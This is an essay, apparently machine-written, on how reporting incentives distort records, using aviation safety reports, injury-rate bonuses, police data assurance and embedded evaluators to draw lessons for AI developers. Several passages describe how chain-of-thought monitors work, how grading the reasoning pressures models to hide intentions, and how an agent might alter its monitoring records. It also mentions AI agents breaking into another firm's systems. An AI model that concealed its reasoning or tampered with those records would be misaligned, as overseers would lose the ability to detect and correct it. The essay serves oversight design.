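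Suppose the complaints company lets a research team listen to calls on these terms. The team reports that a branch logs 22% of its complaints as enquiries, but not which clerks do it. Head office can rewrite the recording rule or retrain the whole branch, but it cannot find the one clerk who may be responsible for most of the errors. This is a real loss to management, which the company can reduce by letting supervisors act on anything they discover themselves.

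Confidentiality is also difficult in small groups. If a branch has two clerks who take equal numbers of complaints, and one knows that she mislogs none, she can work out from the branch's overall rate that her colleague mislogs 44%. A later government can also withdraw the promise of confidentiality. Margo Anderson and William Seltzer found that in 1943, after a wartime law had lifted the protection, the US Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

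Monitors read an AI model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but, as METR noted, training against that reasoning puts pressure on the model to hide its intentions. Developers could use a one-way flow of information that lets monitors see the reasoning but keeps it from the automatic graders that score each attempt.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out initial guidelines for developers. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see the reasoning.

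Graders saw the reasoning of OpenAI's recent models during some of their training, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. OpenAI's analysis suggested that these lapses had not made the reasoning less useful to monitors, and the reviewer mostly agreed. OpenAI still aims to hide the reasoning from graders, because it expects that enough pressure from grading would make the reasoning less useful to monitors.

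The rule has a drawback much like the one head office faces. A developer that reads a model's plan to cheat has to catch and penalise the cheating itself, rather than train the model not to write such plans. Even then the separation is incomplete, since the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, and training on one may change the other.

### Protected reporting in aviation

Pilots make mistakes that nobody outside the cockpit notices. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, an airline crash in 1974 revealed how little the parties in American aviation were telling each other. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates and punishes pilots, set up a voluntary reporting programme the next year. It soon handed the reports over to the space agency NASA because it expected people to report more if their regulator could not see who they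 were.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two protections. The first is confidentiality. NASA time-stamps the strip of the form that identifies the reporter, returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy, and then deletes anything in the report that could identify the people involved. The second is that the FAA may not ask for the reports, or use them or anything derived from them to punish anyone. Reports of crimes and accidents are exceptions. NASA sends these to the FAA with the names still attached, and also sends crime reports to the Justice Department and accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board.

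The second protection is a limited immunity, which matters when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, such as from radar. It may still make a formal finding against the pilot, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

- she broke the rule inadvertently;
- the case did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence or qualification;
- the FAA has not found her in violation in an enforcement case in the previous five years;
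- she can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip is the pilot's proof that she filed a report. The limits on immunity answer fairly well the objection that it excuses carelessness. The FAA can record a violation while waiving the penalty, so a pilot who benefits once will usually have no such protection if she commits another violation within five years.

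The FAA says that NASA has never breached the confidentiality of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is good evidence that a public body can keep such a promise for decades. The programme's history cannot show how many accidents the reports have prevented, because there is no comparable group of pilots who flew without it. NASA (2021) lists the system's principles as voluntary participation, confidentiality, independence and freedom from punishment, but its history does not show which matters most.

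Voluntary reports cannot measure how often errors happen, because

reports = errors × share that someone reports × reports per reported error

and only the first of these is the error rate. AOPA notes that pilots often file in order to qualify for the waiver, so they probably report more of the errors that they think the FAA has seen. The number of reports per error varies too. Two pilots cannot share the immunity from a single report, as Gilbert (2007), in *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system*, explains, so a careful crew files two.

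Suppose pilots make 100 altitude errors near a busy airport with close radar coverage. They report 60% of them, an average of 1.5 times each, for a total of 90 reports. Near a quiet airport they make 200 errors but report only 20%, an average of 1.2 times each, for a total of 48. The quiet airport has twice the errors but about half the reports. If the reports are true, analysts who match the duplicates can conclude only that at least 60 errors occurred near the busy airport and at least 40 near the quiet one. But they can learn from a single report that two nearby beacons have confusingly similar names, which they could not learn from a count.

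An independent body could collect reports of near misses from AI developers' staff, as one already does from pilots. Hiding the source would be much harder, because there are many pilots but only a few leading AI companies. If a report described hundreds of AI agents breaking into another firm's systems, readers would know at once which developer it came from.

Staff may also doubt that they are safe from dismissal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Zvi writes that OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. The stated reason was how they had shared information during an outside safety collaboration. Zvi argues that the dismissals, justified or not, may make colleagues more cautious.

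A lawsuit can have a similar effect. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If a state can use a company's incident count against it, staff have a reason to open fewer tickets. Aviation's exceptions suggest a compromise in which the law protects reports of near misses but not of serious harm.

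### Rewards for low injury counts

Many employers have paid workers for keeping the number of reported injuries low. Researchers call such schemes *rate-based*. If a team of 20 loses a bonus of $200 each because one member reports a sprained wrist, her report costs the team $4,000. *Behaviour-based* schemes instead reward actions such as suggesting a safety improvement or reporting a near miss.

A 2010 survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that 22% of American manufacturers had rate-based schemes and 14% had behaviour-based ones, according to ECRI's *GAO Report* (2012). Since only 25% had any scheme, about 11% must have had both.

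Business Insurance's *Rate based safety programs may discourage reporting* (2012) describes an example from the GAO, a refinery in Texas City that tied bonuses to low injury rates. An explosion there killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. The example does not show that the bonuses suppressed any reports or contributed to the explosion. Even if accurate, a low count of sprains and cuts would be a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

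There is little systematic evidence on whether incentive schemes affect injury reporting. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) identified six studies of such schemes. Two examined reporting and neither found a relationship, although several experts believed there was one. In a later survey of apprentice carpenters, Hester Lipscomb and colleagues (2013) found that injury reporting was half as common where employers disciplined people for getting hurt. Otherwise they found little association between incentive schemes and reporting. The survey relied on what workers said about their own workplaces, and employers who discipline injured workers may also discourage reporting in other ways. Still, these results suggest that punishment discourages reporting more than the loss of a prize does.

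Since 2018, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has generally allowed employers to use incentive schemes that reward low injury rates, provided they take care not to discourage reporting. However, the GAO notes that OSHA bars these schemes in its programme that exempts model employers from routine inspections.

An AI developer that paid a team a bonus for each quarter without a serious incident would give every member a reason to grade borderline cases as minor. Paying for reports of near misses would avoid this. It would also produce more reports, so the company could not then use changes in their number to judge whether danger was rising or falling.

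### Quality assurance from outside

Statisticians often publish figures from records that they did not make. After the English police figures lost their official status in 2014, the UK's statistics regulator introduced a framework called Quality Assurance of Administrative Data, which makes the publisher responsible for finding out how those records came about. It has four practice areas, illustrated here with questions for the police and for an AI developer:

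| Practice area | Police records | AI monitoring data |
|---|---|---|
| Operational context and data collection | Do targets affect what officers record? | What depends on the number of flags? |
| Communication with data suppliers | Do forces report changes to their systems? | Do engineers tell analysts when they change a monitor? |
| Suppliers' own checks | How does each force check its records? | Who rereads the reviewers' decisions? |
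| The publisher's investigations and documentation | Have statisticians compared the records with other sources? | Has the company published an error rate from a random sample? |

The publisher then chooses basic, enhanced or comprehensive assurance (a fourth level means no assurance), depending on how likely the data are to have quality problems and how much the public relies on them. A count of library loans might need only basic assurance, while crime figures score high on both and need comprehensive assurance.

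The framework has not worked well for crime figures so far. In 2024, when it was nine years old, the Office for Statistics Regulation found that the Home Office's oversight of police data was still inadequate and posed a significant risk to the statistics. It told the department to apply the framework, which had evidently been easy to leave unused, and to pool what it knew with the inspectorate and the national statistics office.

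A more basic objection is that a level of assurance describes how thoroughly someone has investigated the data, not how accurate the data are. A statistician could document every step of a process that leaves out one crime in five, and the publisher would still need an audit sample to estimate the error.

The closest equivalent at an AI developer is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI now says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, but it describes full safety cases as something to work towards. The guidelines cover only training, as The Indian Express points out, so they do not apply to records of how models behave once customers are using them.

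### Outside evaluators at AI developers

An *embedded evaluator* works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to host such evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six companies then signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

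Anthropic has gone furthest in giving an outside evaluator access. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that by 15 October six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

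A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will study one large training run, and the interpretability company Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

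| Arrangement | Status in November 2026 | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Under way | No access to customer data |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Under way, on biological and chemical weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Early stage | Anthropic pays it directly |
| METR at OpenAI | Agreed for one training run; a broader review of monitors is provisional | Narrower than METR proposed |
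| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed for four months | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or other evidence, to publish what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Agreed for six weeks; a longer review intended for 2027 | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| White House accord | Signed | Voluntary |
| Graders that do not see reasoning | Published guideline | Past lapses |

At Anthropic, METR can question staff about how a monitor works, but it has no access to customer data, so it cannot randomly sample customers' sessions to find out what the monitor missed. It may learn more about missed cases at OpenAI, where it has access to the training run's monitoring records and can search for failures that the monitors overlooked.

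Zvi welcomes OpenAI's pilots but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages, may talk only to certain staff, and have not been asked to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He is right that this is not employee-level access, though OpenAI could still build on the pilots. They are also too short, because a company can be unusually careful for six weeks. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

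The developers also choose their evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat once chose their auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, while some evaluators have called in an open letter for a ban on such ties. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model for part of the solution. It requires the largest online platforms to pay for an annual independent audit and excludes any firm that has recently sold the platform other services connected with what it would audit, but it still lets the platform choose the auditor.

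Apollo's right to describe its own limits partly compensates for these weaknesses. If OpenAI declines to confirm something its staff have said, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it affects the conclusions, so readers at least know where the gap is.

### Controls on the record

An edit log shows who changed an entry and when, limited permissions reduce the number of people who can change it, and a written reason gives a later reviewer something to check. The reason must be specific, such as "Video shows no weapon", which the reviewer can check against the video, rather than just "corrected". These measures deter people only if somebody reads the log, and in Washington nobody routinely read it.

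Controls can also leave errors uncorrected. Suppose supervisors reclassify 1,000 reports a month, and 950 of these changes are right. If a compulsory second approval deters them from making a tenth of the good changes, 95 reports stay wrong, while the approval can prevent at most 50 bad changes. Notifying the officer who wrote the report does less harm, because the change still goes through and the officer can object if it is wrong.

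An edit log also does not show pressure applied before the first entry. If a supervisor telephones an officer and talks her out of recording a burglary, there is no edit to find. Institutions that control editing therefore also need to compare their records with the original calls.

AI developers have an extra reason to protect the record, because the agent being monitored may be able to alter it. OpenAI's guidelines recommend keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, which nobody can later edit. Staff can still change how they classify what the transcripts show, so developers should also log every regraded incident and every change to a monitor's threshold, with the reason and the count under the old setting.

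### Removing or softening targets

If stakes cause the distortion, an organisation can reduce them, for example by replacing a threshold with a sliding scale. Suppose a complaints desk expects 100 complaints, and staff consider the risk of discipline for relabelling each one as bad as losing £40. A bonus of £1,000 for fewer than 80 complaints makes it worthwhile to relabel 21, since the total risk is equivalent to losing £840. A scale that pays £25 for each complaint below 100 removes the incentive to relabel. But it also pays only £525 for a genuine fall to 79, so staff have less reason to fix the causes of complaints. If the scale pays £50 per complaint, relabelling becomes worthwhile again, even for desks too far above 80 to gain from it under the threshold.

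Easing a target, or removing it only at the national level, may change little. Many English police forces set their own crime targets after the government dropped the national ones. Emergency departments still had a spike in patients leaving just before four hours after the government eased the four-hour target to 95% of patients.

Removing an indicator entirely can reduce real performance. Wales stopped publishing league tables of secondary schools in 2001, while England continued. Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth (2013) compared similar schools in the two countries and found that Welsh pupils' exam results fell behind by a total of about two grades per pupil across all subjects. The best quarter of schools was largely unaffected. The tables had counted exam results, so some of the gap may reflect less coaching for exams, but it would be rash to assume that all of it does. Abolishing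 the emergency target could do more harm, because there is evidence that it saved lives.

An AI developer would have to make the same judgement for each of its indicators. A target for merged code might be worth keeping if someone also measures what the code achieves. The argument for a target on serious incidents is weaker, because the people who would have to meet it often decide which incidents count as serious. The company could drop that target and still use each incident to find the fault behind it, but it cannot stop regulators, customers and courts from attaching consequences to the number of incidents.
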